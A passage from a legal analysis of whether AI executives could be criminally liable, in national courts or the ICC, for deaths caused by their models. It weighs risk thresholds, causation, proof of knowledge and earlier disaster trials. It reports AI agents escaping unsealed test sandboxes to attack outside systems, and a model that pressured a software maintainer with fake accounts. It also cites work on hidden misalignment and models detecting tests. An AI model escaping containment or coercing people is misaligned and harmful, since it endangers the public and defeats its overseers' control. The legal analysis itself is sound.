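| Recklessness, Model Penal Code | Showing a gross deviation when rivals take similar risks | Enough for a trial in some states, with an uncertain verdict |
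| Recklessness, *R v G & R* | Showing that the release was unreasonable | The easiest test to meet, though more useful for public nuisance than for homicide |
| Gross negligence, England | Showing that a 1 in 1,000 risk of death was "serious and obvious" | Probably an acquittal |
| *Dolus eventualis* | Showing that she accepted the deaths | Not met |
| Conscious negligence, Italy | Identifying a precaution that she should have taken | Possible, if the precaution existed |

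A murder charge in the United States would probably fail. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission would limit extreme indifference to extreme deviations from reasonable care, and she did roughly what her competitors did.

#### A different probability

If the evaluators had put the chance at 1 in 10, the expected death toll from the release would have been 1,000. Almost any jury would find that risk substantial, and the chief executive could hardly claim that her competitors were taking similar risks. The risk would also be serious and obvious enough for gross negligence. She might still avoid a finding of *dolus eventualis*, although Italian judges treat a high probability as one sign that a defendant accepted the harm.

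If the risk were 1 in a million, expected deaths would be 0.01 and hardly any prosecutor would bring the case. An English court could still find that she was aware of a risk, but taking it would probably be reasonable if the model was useful.

The difficult cases are in between. At a risk of 1 in 60,000, the release would cause as many deaths on average as a turn at Russian roulette, but many people would consider it a respectable business decision. One reason is that the model, unlike the game, has benefits. Another is probably that people, including jurors, find it hard to take small probabilities seriously.

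#### Different precautions

Suppose instead that the company's engineers had offered the chief executive a fix that would take two weeks to install and cut the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Refusing it would gain the company two weeks of sales and add nine expected deaths.

This affects the case more than any plausible change in the probability would. The prosecutor would only have to argue that it was wrong to release the model two weeks early, not that it was wrong to release it at all. The benefit to cancer patients would barely help the defence, because about 15 of them would die in those two weeks, and the company could have avoided even those deaths by letting hospitals start at once. If her rivals had already installed similar fixes, the gross deviation would also be fairly clear. An English jury could convict her of gross negligence if it thought the risk was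 serious and obvious enough. An Italian court would have the missing precaution it needed to find conscious negligence, as it did with the fire protection in Turin.

If she had installed the fix and the disaster had happened anyway, she would have a good defence. Juries in Alaska decide how culpable a killing was by weighing the social value of the conduct, the size of the risk, what the defendant knew and what precautions the defendant took. Installing the fix would count in her favour as a precaution, and it would have cut the risk to a tenth.

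#### Sincere disbelief

Now suppose the chief executive read the report and thought it was nonsense. Under the Model Penal Code and the English test, people who are unaware of a risk are not reckless, however obvious the risk is. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a motorist who lights a cigarette while filling a car with petrol. Unless he wanted to die, he almost certainly was not thinking about the risk of an explosion, so he was negligent at most.

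Unlike the motorist, the chief executive had been told about the danger. She could be completely unaware of it only if she was sure that the evaluators were wrong. If she thought there was a 10% chance that they were right, and no danger otherwise, her own estimate would be 1 in 10,000, or one expected death. She would then be aware of a smaller risk, and the jury would have to decide whether it was substantial. Few people who run AI companies could honestly say they were certain. If she claimed to have been, the jury would judge that claim by the evidence of what she wrote and said.

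The philosopher of law Findlay Stark argues that defendants are normally reckless only if they reasonably believe that they are exposing others to a risk. This extra condition could help executives who worried that their system was dangerous. On his view, an executive who unreasonably accepted a risk estimate that evaluators had reached by a hopeless method would not be reckless. That seems right when there is no real danger, but it would give defence lawyers a reason to attack the evaluators' methods in court.

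Disbelieving the report would give the executive a much weaker defense against a charge of negligence. A prosecutor in an American state could charge her with negligent homicide and argue that a reasonable executive would have taken the report seriously. In England the prosecution would still have to prove that the risk was serious and obvious, which is difficult if respectable experts agreed with her. In Italy her disbelief would reduce conscious negligence to ordinary negligence, since she would not have foreseen the deaths.

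### What would settle the dispute

A legislature could set a limit on acceptable risk. Regulators of other dangerous industries already do something similar. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treated the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated probability was above 1 in 5,000 a year. The hypothetical release would exceed that limit, with five times the probability and 200 times as many deaths.

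The Netherlands has been stricter than Britain about large accidents. Its guideline for chemical plants allowed a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills ten people, but only 1 in 10 million for one that kills a hundred. If the same rule were extended to accidents that kill 10,000, the limit would be 1 in 100 billion. No AI company could show its model was that safe. Adopting the Dutch rule might therefore amount to banning frontier AI, while the British rule might allow quite a lot of it.

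California's frontier AI law specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely it must be. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

One weakness of a numerical limit is that estimates of AI risk depend heavily on who makes them. A company with a limit of 1 in 5,000 would look for evaluators who thought the risk was 1 in 6,000. The law would have to require estimates from independent evaluators, and would probably also need to ban particular conduct, such as releasing a model before installing an available fix. Despite this weakness, a numerical limit would let executives know before a release how much risk the law allowed.

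The other possibility is an appeal court ruling, which could come about much as *Hall* did. Prosecutors would charge an executive with reckless endangerment after a near miss, the trial judge would dismiss the case because the chance of disaster was too small, and the state would appeal. The higher court would then have to decide whether the number of people who might have died can make a small risk substantial. Its decision would bind only one state, but others with similar definitions might well follow it. In *Hall*, the Colorado court relied on cases from Utah, Connecticut and Wyoming.

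Such a ruling would leave juries to decide, case by case, whether a release was unjustifiable and a gross deviation from reasonable conduct. A statute could settle more of these questions in advance. Without one, executives who refused a cheap precaution are the most likely to be convicted. An executive who took an enormous risk would have a good chance of acquittal if they had followed the usual procedures.

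## Could a prosecutor prove the case against a named person?

A prosecutor has to prove every element of the offence against an executive personally, beyond reasonable doubt, so an executive who was reckless in law can still be acquitted. The chief executive in the traffic-light example had read that her model tended to break into outside systems but still approved a test with a live internet connection. If jurors thought only that she had probably caused the six deaths and had probably understood the danger, they would have to acquit her.

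### Causation

The prosecution must first show that the six people would not have died but for her decision. This may be fairly easy when a company runs its own model on its own computers. The logs would contain the commands the model sent to the traffic controllers, and the model would have had no connection to those controllers without her approval.

Almost any disaster has many but-for causes, including the investor who funded the company, so courts also require legal causation, which means a link close enough to justify blame. Under section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code, a reckless defendant is responsible for a result within the risk she knew about. She is also responsible for an unexpected result if it involves the same kind of harm and is not "too remote or accidental". If the evaluators had warned her about factory machinery and the model took over traffic lights instead, she would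 probably still be liable. She probably would not be liable if the model published a false news story that set off a fatal riot.

The model's behaviour is unlikely to break the causal link. A free choice by another adult can break it, but the law does not treat software as a person who makes choices. Marjorie Knoller's dogs attacked without any command from her, and a jury still held her responsible. Krook argues that when an AI agent commits a crime nobody asked for, the developer escapes liability because it did not foresee the behaviour. This objection is about knowledge, and it has become much weaker since AI agents broke into several companies' systems in 2026.

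#### Criminal users

Causation is harder to prove when someone else deliberately uses the model to kill. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man. The other man, an adult, had chosen to inject himself, so the supplier had not caused his death. An English developer whose model helped a terrorist make a poison could argue that the terrorist's choice broke the chain of causation.

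American courts are more willing to hold a defendant responsible for a death caused by another person's crime if that crime was foreseeable. In 2024, Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their 15-year-old son shot and killed four students at his school. They had given him access to a gun, and on the morning of the shooting the school had shown them a violent drawing he had made. The Crumbleys knew which person was dangerous, whereas an AI executive usually knows only that a few of her millions of users are likely to be, unless staff have told her about a particular account.

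A jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, also helps the defence. Krook points out that the company can say it tried to prevent this. He thinks a developer might still be criminally negligent if its own tests had shown that the model would help with cyberattacks and it had added no safeguards. He also warns that common-law courts are reluctant to punish people for failing to act. The exceptions include people who could have controlled the wrongdoer, such as a car owner who sits beside a speeding driver and lets him speed. Krook says a developer is not in that position when a stranger types a prompt. However, a company running its own agents does have that kind of control, since its staff can watch the test and stop it.

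Krook considers five situations, each with four possible defendants, and finds clear liability in only one of the 20 combinations, where a user sets out to commit a crime. In ten others, liability depends on what the person knew or intended, or on negligence. Five of the remaining nine concern the AI agent itself, which no court can try, so the count overstates the gap. His results for developers are still discouraging for prosecutors. He thinks liability is very unlikely when many agents work together, especially if they come from different companies, because each developer can say it could not have foreseen what the group would do.

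#### Models that other people have altered

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, a stranger retrains the model to remove its safeguards, and a third person uses the altered version to attack a water plant. To hold the executive who approved the release responsible for the attack, the prosecution would have to show that she caused it despite the other two people's choices. It could argue that both choices were foreseeable, because people routinely strip the safeguards from published models. That argument would be stronger if the company's evaluators had told her how little the retraining would cost and what the model could do afterwards.

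There may also be doubt about which model the attacker used. When people use a model through its developer's website, the developer has records of their requests and the model's responses. A downloaded model can run on a private computer, leaving the developer with no record. Krook thinks developers would be hard to prosecute when nobody can identify the user, since without logs it may be impossible to tell whether the agent misbehaved or followed instructions.

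#### A rival's model would have done the same

Arguing that the attacker could have used a competitor's model would probably fail as a defence, because a model the attacker did not use did not contribute to the deaths.

The argument is much better if the attacker used several models. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking heroin along with several other drugs, and the experts could not say whether he would have survived without the heroin. The Supreme Court ruled that the dealer could not receive the longer sentence for a sale that results in death, because prosecutors had not proved that the heroin was a but-for cause. If a terrorist took part of a recipe from each of three chatbots and the rest from a textbook, a prosecutor might be unable to prove that any one chatbot was necessary.

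An endangerment offence would avoid most of these problems, though the prosecution would still have to connect the defendant's decision to the danger.

### What the person knew

Few defendants admit they knew that people might die. Prosecutors usually have to prove this knowledge from what the person read, wrote and heard, and the dates matter. A warning that reached the chief executive the day after she approved a test does not show that she knew of the danger when she approved it, though it might help convict her of letting the test continue.

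#### Public warnings

AI leaders have said an unusual amount in public about the dangers of their own products. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. In his November essay, Amodei went further and proposed laws to limit how fast this can happen.

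A prosecutor could use such statements to stop a defendant from claiming that he had never considered the danger. They would prove little more, because the prosecutor must show that he was aware of the danger in this particular model. Similarly, a car company's chief executive who laments road deaths has not admitted to knowing that the brakes on his new model are faulty. The defence could add that people who campaign for slower development and stricter laws do not sound indifferent to human life.

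#### Risk reports

Some companies also publish detailed assessments of the danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) is low, and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. An executive who relied on it could say that experts had examined the danger and reassured her.

But the same document lists ways those conclusions could be wrong. The models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, or might more often realise they are being tested. Anthropic rates catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if severe, hidden misalignment exists throughout a model's behaviour. After a disaster of that kind, a prosecutor would read the passage to the jury. The defence would reply that a company should not be worse off for admitting uncertainty,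 and that Anthropic had considered such misalignment very unlikely.

Outside reviews can give more specific notice. In May 2026, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated AI research. It criticised the company's heavy reliance on a staff survey that had a small sample and insufficiently detailed questions. Anyone at Anthropic who read the review knew that the reasoning had weaknesses. But a poor argument that a model is safe does not show that the model is dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

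#### Tests and objections

The most useful evidence would be a test of the model in question and proof that the defendant understood the result. In the traffic-light example, the prosecution has a report that mentions machinery, but a lawyer would ask what the chief executive had read. If the warning was on page 31 and her summary said there were no blocking issues, the jury might conclude she had been careless about reading, which is negligence.

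A written objection from the head of safety would be stronger evidence than a public warning, particularly if the head of safety named the danger, proposed a remedy and received a reply. A reply such as "I know, but we can't miss the launch" would be close to an admission that the defendant knew of the danger and went ahead anyway. A general complaint that the company was moving too fast would be little better than a public warning.

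Former employees could be important witnesses. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic told the British Parliament in October that they had left over safety concerns. A criminal court would need to hear what each of them had told a particular executive, and when, not just that they were worried enough to resign.

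### The incidents of 2026 as notice

Several organisations disclosed incidents in the second half of 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and found three intrusions it had not noticed. Slabe recounts that the intrusions came from test environments that were not sealed "due to a misunderstanding". Meta made a similar disclosure in August. In October the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published an account of a test it had run in July, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it.

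*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than twice the number of incidents that helped to convict Knoller. But Knoller had held the dogs' leads herself, whereas a prosecutor would have to find out which of the incidents an OpenAI executive had heard about, and how many had put anyone in danger.

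The California Attorney General calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. A civil complaint can leave both possibilities open, but a prosecutor alleging recklessness would have to prove that the defendant ignored the signs rather than missed them. OpenAI says that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. If so, the criminal case would depend on the earlier decision to resume testing after a breach, and on what the person who made that decision had been told about the cause of the breach.

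Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had some notice even before July, because all four took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside the companies that develop them. They had therefore at least considered this risk, although agreeing to take part in a risk assessment is hardly evidence of recklessness.

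Since the disclosures, no head of a leading AI company could plausibly deny knowing that agents sometimes break out of tests and attack other people's computers. Nobody has yet seen an escaped agent kill someone, so for a homicide charge prosecutors would need evidence connecting the known behaviour to a danger to life, such as a test network with a route to a hospital. The incidents would be enough for a new offence that required only awareness that a sandbox was insecure.

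Notice across the whole industry can also help the defence. OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that "every major AI lab" faces the problem, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That response helps to prove awareness, because it implies that the danger is well known. But it also suggests that OpenAI behaved much like everyone else, which makes a gross deviation harder to prove. The British test helps the defence more, because a government institute whose job is AI safety had also let a model run with internet access and its cyber safeguards off. This excuse will be less convincing for tests carried out after the institute published what had happened.

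### Knowledge spread over many people

Suppose an evaluator knows that a model can escape from weak sandboxes, an engineer knows that the model's sandbox has an unrepaired flaw, and a network manager knows that the test computers can reach a hospital's supplier. Together they know enough to see that patients are in danger. None of them is reckless, because each knows only one of these facts, and the chief executive may know none of them.

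American courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew to convict a company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court approved an instruction that let the jury treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. No equivalent rule applies to individuals. A prosecutor has to show that one person learned the separate facts, perhaps at a meeting or from a briefing paper.

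An executive cannot always protect herself by refusing to find out how dangerous a system is. The Model Penal Code treats people as knowing a fact if they are aware that it is highly probable, unless they actually believe it is untrue. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who told her evaluators to stop putting their findings in writing might meet that test, but one who was busy and never asked would not.

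Disagreement among experts also creates doubt. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research, contrary to Anthropic's own assessment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the evidence as showing that a threshold had been crossed. If specialists can disagree about the same company's data, a defence lawyer will argue that a chief executive was entitled to believe her own staff.

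Disagreement about the danger would give an executive only limited protection. If she knew that competent people put the risk at 1 in 100 while others put it near zero, she knew there might be a danger. The disagreement would protect her best if she had looked into it, and hardly at all if her own evaluators agreed with one another and only the sales department dissented.

### Evidence the company controls

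METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence outsiders may be unable to see. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even a jury that saw all of it might therefore be unsure.

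A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full version of METR's report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a reply titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), responded the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

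A company can redact text without having something to hide, so a jury should not infer from a redaction that the chief executive knew people might die. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a separate review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), or to remove any passage from it, and did neither.

American prosecutors have stronger powers than a parliamentary committee that requests information by letter. A grand jury can order a company to produce documents, and the company cannot refuse on the ground that they would incriminate it. Investigators can also search its offices with a warrant and call METR's staff to describe what they saw. The main exception is legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients made to seek or give legal advice. If a company has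 its lawyers run the investigation after an incident, it may be able to keep some of the findings secret.

Investigators also have to know what to ask for. California's attorney general complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to Smalley. This is one side's account in a dispute over a civil investigation. If it is accurate, it suggests that a state can spend months investigating the most closely watched AI incident of the year without learning who decided what.

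### Trials after earlier disasters

Prosecutors have had mixed results against individuals after disasters involving companies, as five well-known cases show.

| Defendants | Deaths | Main charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three TEPCO executives, Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | More than 40 hospital patients | Professional negligence causing death | Acquitted in 2019; two acquittals became final in 2025, after the third man had died |
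| Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, Deepwater Horizon oil rig, 2010 | 11 workers | Manslaughter and water pollution | No manslaughter conviction; Kaluza acquitted of pollution, Vidrine given probation for it |
| Mark Forkner, Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 in two crashes | Fraud | Acquitted in 2022 |
| Stewart Parnell, contaminated peanuts, 2008 and 2009 | 9 consumers | Fraud and selling adulterated food | Convicted in 2014; 28 years in prison |
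| Don Blankenship, Upper Big Branch coal mine, 2010 | 29 miners | Conspiracy to break safety rules; false statements to investors | Convicted in 2015 of the conspiracy only; one year in prison |

#### Fukushima

The TEPCO case is the closest parallel to a prosecution over catastrophic AI, because it concerned an unlikely disaster that some experts had warned about. In 2008 the company calculated, from a government earthquake assessment, that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the plant. Sakae Muto, one of the executives, asked for further study of the method and did not order a sea wall. In 2011 a tsunami of roughly that size knocked out the plant's power. Patients from nearby hospitals died during and after a chaotic evacuation.

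DW's *Japan clears executives in Fukushima disaster case* (2019) explains that ordinary prosecutors twice declined the case for lack of evidence, so state-appointed lawyers had to take over. They argued that the three men knew a tsunami of more than 10 metres could cut the power and lead to a major accident. According to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*, the trial judge ruled that the men could not have foreseen the earthquake and tsunami. The court doubted that the government's assessment was reliable enough to oblige them to shut down the plant until they had protected it.

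The Supreme Court agreed that a tsunami of that size was unforeseeable, Newsday reported. The ruling ended the only criminal trial over the Fukushima accident, according to AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025).

The executives in the Japanese case had received a figure for their own plant, and the charge did not even require recklessness. An AI executive who had received only a disputed estimate would therefore have good reason to cite the case, though it has no authority outside Japan. Her defence would be weaker if she could have made the system safe without shutting it down, because the Japanese court was reluctant to require a step as drastic as a shutdown on uncertain evidence.

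Judges can also disagree about the same facts. The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs* noted that the criminal appeal ruling was at odds with a civil case in which a court had ordered former executives to pay Tepco about 13 trillion yen for failing to prevent the accident. An appeal court overturned the award in June 2025.

#### Deepwater Horizon

Kaluza and Vidrine were BP's senior supervisors on the rig. Before the explosion, they should have realized from strange readings in a pressure test that the well was not sealed. They accepted a mistaken explanation for the readings and let the work continue. Prosecutors charged them with manslaughter over all 11 deaths.

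A judge dismissed half of the manslaughter counts because they were based on an old shipping statute that did not cover the men's jobs. Prosecutors dropped the rest in 2015 because they concluded that they could not prove gross negligence. Misreading a test is poor evidence of gross negligence when others on the rig misread it too. BP had already pleaded guilty to 11 counts of manslaughter and agreed to pay $4 billion. No senior executive stood trial for the deaths, although investigators also blamed decisions made on shore.

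#### Boeing

Prosecutors said Forkner had hidden a software change from the regulator so that airlines would not have to pay for extra pilot training. They had a 2016 message in which he told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The word "unknowingly" helped the defence, because fraud requires an intent to deceive. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change. The jury acquitted him in less than two hours.

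Forkner's message shows the risk of relying on incriminating emails. It may be just as hard to convict an AI researcher based on a joke that a model "will probably kill us all."

#### The two convictions

Parnell owned the Peanut Corporation of America, which sent customers certificates stating that its products were free of salmonella when the products had not been tested or had tested positive. When he learned that test results were delayed, he wrote "just ship it" in an email. Former managers pleaded guilty, and one testified against him. The prosecution had only to prove that he knew the certificates were false. It did not charge him with killing anyone or present evidence of the nine deaths to the jury.

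Blankenship ran Massey Energy, whose Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia exploded in April 2010. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to break mine safety rules and did not try to prove that he had caused the explosion. They showed the jury that he received regular lists of violations and frequent reports on how much coal the mine was producing. He had also recorded his own telephone calls. In one, he worried that a memo about the company's safety failings would be a terrible document to have to hand over in a lawsuit if a miner died.

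Both convictions depended on the defendant's knowledge of a simple fact, such as a failed test or a list of violations. Neither jury had to decide how likely a disaster was or whether the defendant understood the odds. The sentences differed greatly because the fraud statutes carried long prison terms, while the mine safety offence was a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year.

Prosecutors sometimes prove culpable homicide after an industrial disaster, as they did after the ThyssenKrupp fire, but fire is a far more familiar danger than an escaped AI agent. The most promising criminal case against an AI executive might therefore be that they lied to investors or a regulator about a test result. That would be easier to prove than recklessness about mass death, but it would not cover an executive who was honest about taking a terrible risk.

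### Records that would make proof easier

A law could require someone with authority to sign each important deployment decision. The signed record would list the evidence that person had seen, any objections from safety staff, and the company's reasons for going ahead. In the traffic-light example, the prosecution would no longer have to argue over whether the chief executive had reached page 31. Kierans and colleagues recommend documenting how companies weigh risks against benefits, and they point to aviation, where developers must keep traceable records of safety-critical software throughout its life.

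A duty to report incidents quickly would create a dated record of them. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who found that the new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face break-in. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would introduce incident reporting and independent audits. If executives had to sign the reports, they could not later say that nobody had told them about the incidents, and the regulator would have a copy the company could not edit.

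A signed certification does not always lead to a conviction. After the Enron scandal, Congress required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and created prison terms for knowingly certifying false ones. The first chief executive tried under the law was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. He said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him of every charge.

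People who fear prosecution may write less down. Companies already do this to avoid losing lawsuits. In 2024 the judge in the US government's competition case against Google said he was taken aback by how hard the company had tried to avoid creating a paper trail, including by letting employees' chat messages be deleted automatically. An AI executive could similarly ask her evaluators to phone her and never email. The prosecution would then depend on whether the jury believed the evaluators' memory of the calls.

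Kierans and her co-authors expect good records to protect careful developers, citing research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough documentation can reduce a nuclear operator's liability. That seems right for a company that can show it fixed the problems it found. But a manager who has found a serious problem and wants to go ahead anyway has less reason to keep such records, and those are the records a prosecutor most needs. According to the same paper, Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures before Fukushima while practising a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

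Lawmakers could reduce the advantage of staying silent by making it an offence to deploy a frontier model without the required record. The prosecutor would then only need to show that the record was missing or false and that the defendant was responsible for it. An executive could still fill the record with bland phrases, so the law would also have to let evaluators and safety staff report directly to a regulator. If their reports described a danger that her record left out, and they could show they had told her about it, the prosecutor would have much better evidence of what she knew than any public warning could provide.

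## Could the International Criminal Court try such a case?

An ICC prosecutor would need the same evidence as a national one about what an executive knew and decided, but would first have to overcome several legal obstacles. Suppose the model that cut off the power in midwinter came from a company in California, and the 10,000 people who died lived in Poland, a member of the court. If the Polish government asked the ICC to try the chief executive who approved the release, the court would almost certainly have to refuse under the current Rome Statute.

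### The crimes the court can try

Article 5 of the Rome Statute limits the court to genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Article 22 requires judges to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly, not extend them by analogy, and resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. An ICC prosecutor therefore has much less room than a prosecutor in Pennsylvania to argue that an old offence covers software.

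Genocide and aggression, two of the court's four crimes, are easy to rule out. The chief executive had no genocidal intent (article 6), and aggression (article 8 *bis*) applies only to people who can control or direct a state's political or military action, which excludes almost every AI executive.

Crimes against humanity look more promising, because article 7 includes murder and does not require a war. But the killings must be part of a widespread or systematic attack directed against civilians, and the attack must follow a state or organisational policy. Ten thousand deaths are certainly widespread, but nobody directed the blackout against the people of Poland.

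A company might count as an organisation. When the court's judges authorised an investigation into Kenya's election violence in 2010, the majority asked only whether a group was capable of acts that violate basic human values. Judge Hans-Peter Kaul dissented because he thought the group had to resemble a state. Even on the majority's view, the prosecutor would have to show a policy of attacking civilians. The court's *Elements of Crimes*, which the judges use to interpret the definitions, requires the organisation to "actively promote or encourage" the attack. A deliberate failure to act can be enough in exceptional cases, but only if its conscious aim is to encourage the attack, and a company that skips a safeguard to save two weeks does not have that aim.

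#### Deployment in wartime

An AI case would most likely reach the court as a war crimes case under article 8. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, imagines a general who is under pressure to get results. He dismisses concerns about an autonomous weapon and sends it into a city, although he knows that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The weapon mistakes a school for an enemy compound and kills dozens of children and teachers.

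The general could face a charge of intentionally attacking civilians, or of launching an attack that he knew would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. As Coco points out, the Red Cross commentary on the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions treats recklessness as enough for attacks on civilians, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed it. But the ICC's statute uses the word "intentionally", so its judges might not accept recklessness.

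The crime must also be connected to the conflict. If Poland were at war and the Californian model happened to escape and black out a Polish city, causing the deaths would not be a war crime merely because soldiers were fighting nearby.

Late in 2025 the prosecutor's office published two policies that bear on AI, one on environmental damage and one on crimes committed by cyber means. Both explain how the office intends to use the existing crimes. Under the cyber policy, the office can investigate a military hacker who shuts down a hospital much as it would a soldier who shells one. The policy could also help it prosecute someone who used an AI model as a weapon. But a policy cannot add a crime to article 5, so neither document covers a company that loses control of its model in peacetime.

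### Whose conduct, and where

Even if the deaths did fit one of the four crimes, the court could charge the chief executive but not her company, because article 25 allows it to try only natural persons. Article 12 also requires the accused to be a national of a member state or the conduct to have taken place on a member's territory.

Neither the United States nor China is a member, but some people in the industry would still meet the nationality test, such as a British researcher working in San Francisco. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so decisions made there would meet the territorial test whatever the decision-maker's nationality.

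The American chief executive made her decision in California, so the court would have to decide whether her conduct took place in Poland. It faced a similar question after the army of Myanmar, which is not a member, drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya people into Bangladesh, which is. In 2018 and 2019 the judges held that the court had jurisdiction because part of the crime of deportation happened when the victims crossed the border. In 2019 they added that conduct can include its consequences, and gave the example of a killing, which requires the victim's death.

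By that reasoning, deaths in Poland would probably bring an American or Chinese executive within the court's territorial jurisdiction. Jurisdiction over an endangerment offence would be harder to establish. If someone in California switched the model off in time, the only effect in Poland might be that people there were briefly in danger, and the judges have not said whether that would be enough for jurisdiction.

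#### Membership

The court had 125 members at the start of December 2026, but seven have given notice of withdrawal. Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali did so in June, Venezuela and Chad in July, Nauru in September and Tajikistan in November. Under article 127, a withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. Tajikistan remains a member until 20 November 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.506.2026.TREATIES-XVIII.10 (Depositary Notification)* (2026). If all seven leave and nobody joins, the court will have 118 members.

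None of the seven departing countries has a leading AI company, so their withdrawal would mainly affect victims. If a foreign model killed people in Chad after July 2027, their deaths would no longer give the court jurisdiction. The court keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed before a country leaves. *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026) gives the example of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines. He took his country out of the court in 2019, but the investigation into his anti-drug campaign continued, and in September 2026 he was in a cell in the Netherlands awaiting trial.

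The court's membership can also recover. Ukraine joined in 2025. Hungary announced that year that it would leave, but its parliament voted to stay after a change of government.

#### How a case begins

Article 13 of the Rome Statute allows three ways to start a case. A member state can refer it, the prosecutor can open an investigation with the judges' permission, or the UN Security Council can refer it.

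A Security Council referral is the only route that avoids the limits in article 12. The council has referred two situations, Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011, and neither Sudan nor Libya was a member of the court. It could in theory refer an AI disaster that killed people only in the United States. However, the United States and China, the two countries with the most to lose from a prosecution of frontier developers, can each veto a referral. China and Russia vetoed one for Syria in 2014.

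#### Priority for national courts

Article 17 makes a case inadmissible if a state with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it, even if that state is not a member of the court. If California's prosecutors were investigating the chief executive for manslaughter over the same release, the ICC would have to leave the case to them, even though manslaughter is not an international crime. The ICC could take the case only if the state was unwilling or unable to investigate or prosecute genuinely, for example if the government had staged a sham trial to protect her.

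A decision not to charge her would usually block the case too, if it followed a genuine investigation. A civil suit like California's against OpenAI probably would not block it, because article 17 is about criminal proceedings.

If the case overcame all these obstacles, Article 63 would still require the defendant to be present at her trial, and the ICC has no police to bring her there. Members must arrest suspects who enter their territory, so a warrant would make it risky for her to visit London or Tokyo. But members do not always comply. In April 2025 Hungary, then still a member, received the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, despite a warrant for his arrest.

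### Intent and knowledge

Article 30 is at least as serious an obstacle as the list of crimes, because it requires a defendant to have acted with "intent and knowledge" unless the statute provides otherwise. Under the text in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, a person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

The court's judges at first disagreed on whether this covered *dolus eventualis*, the acceptance of a foreseen harm. In 2007 the judges who sent Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, for trial thought it did. They reasoned that a court could infer acceptance if the risk was substantial, but that if the risk was low, the prosecution would have to show that the defendant had clearly or expressly accepted the result.

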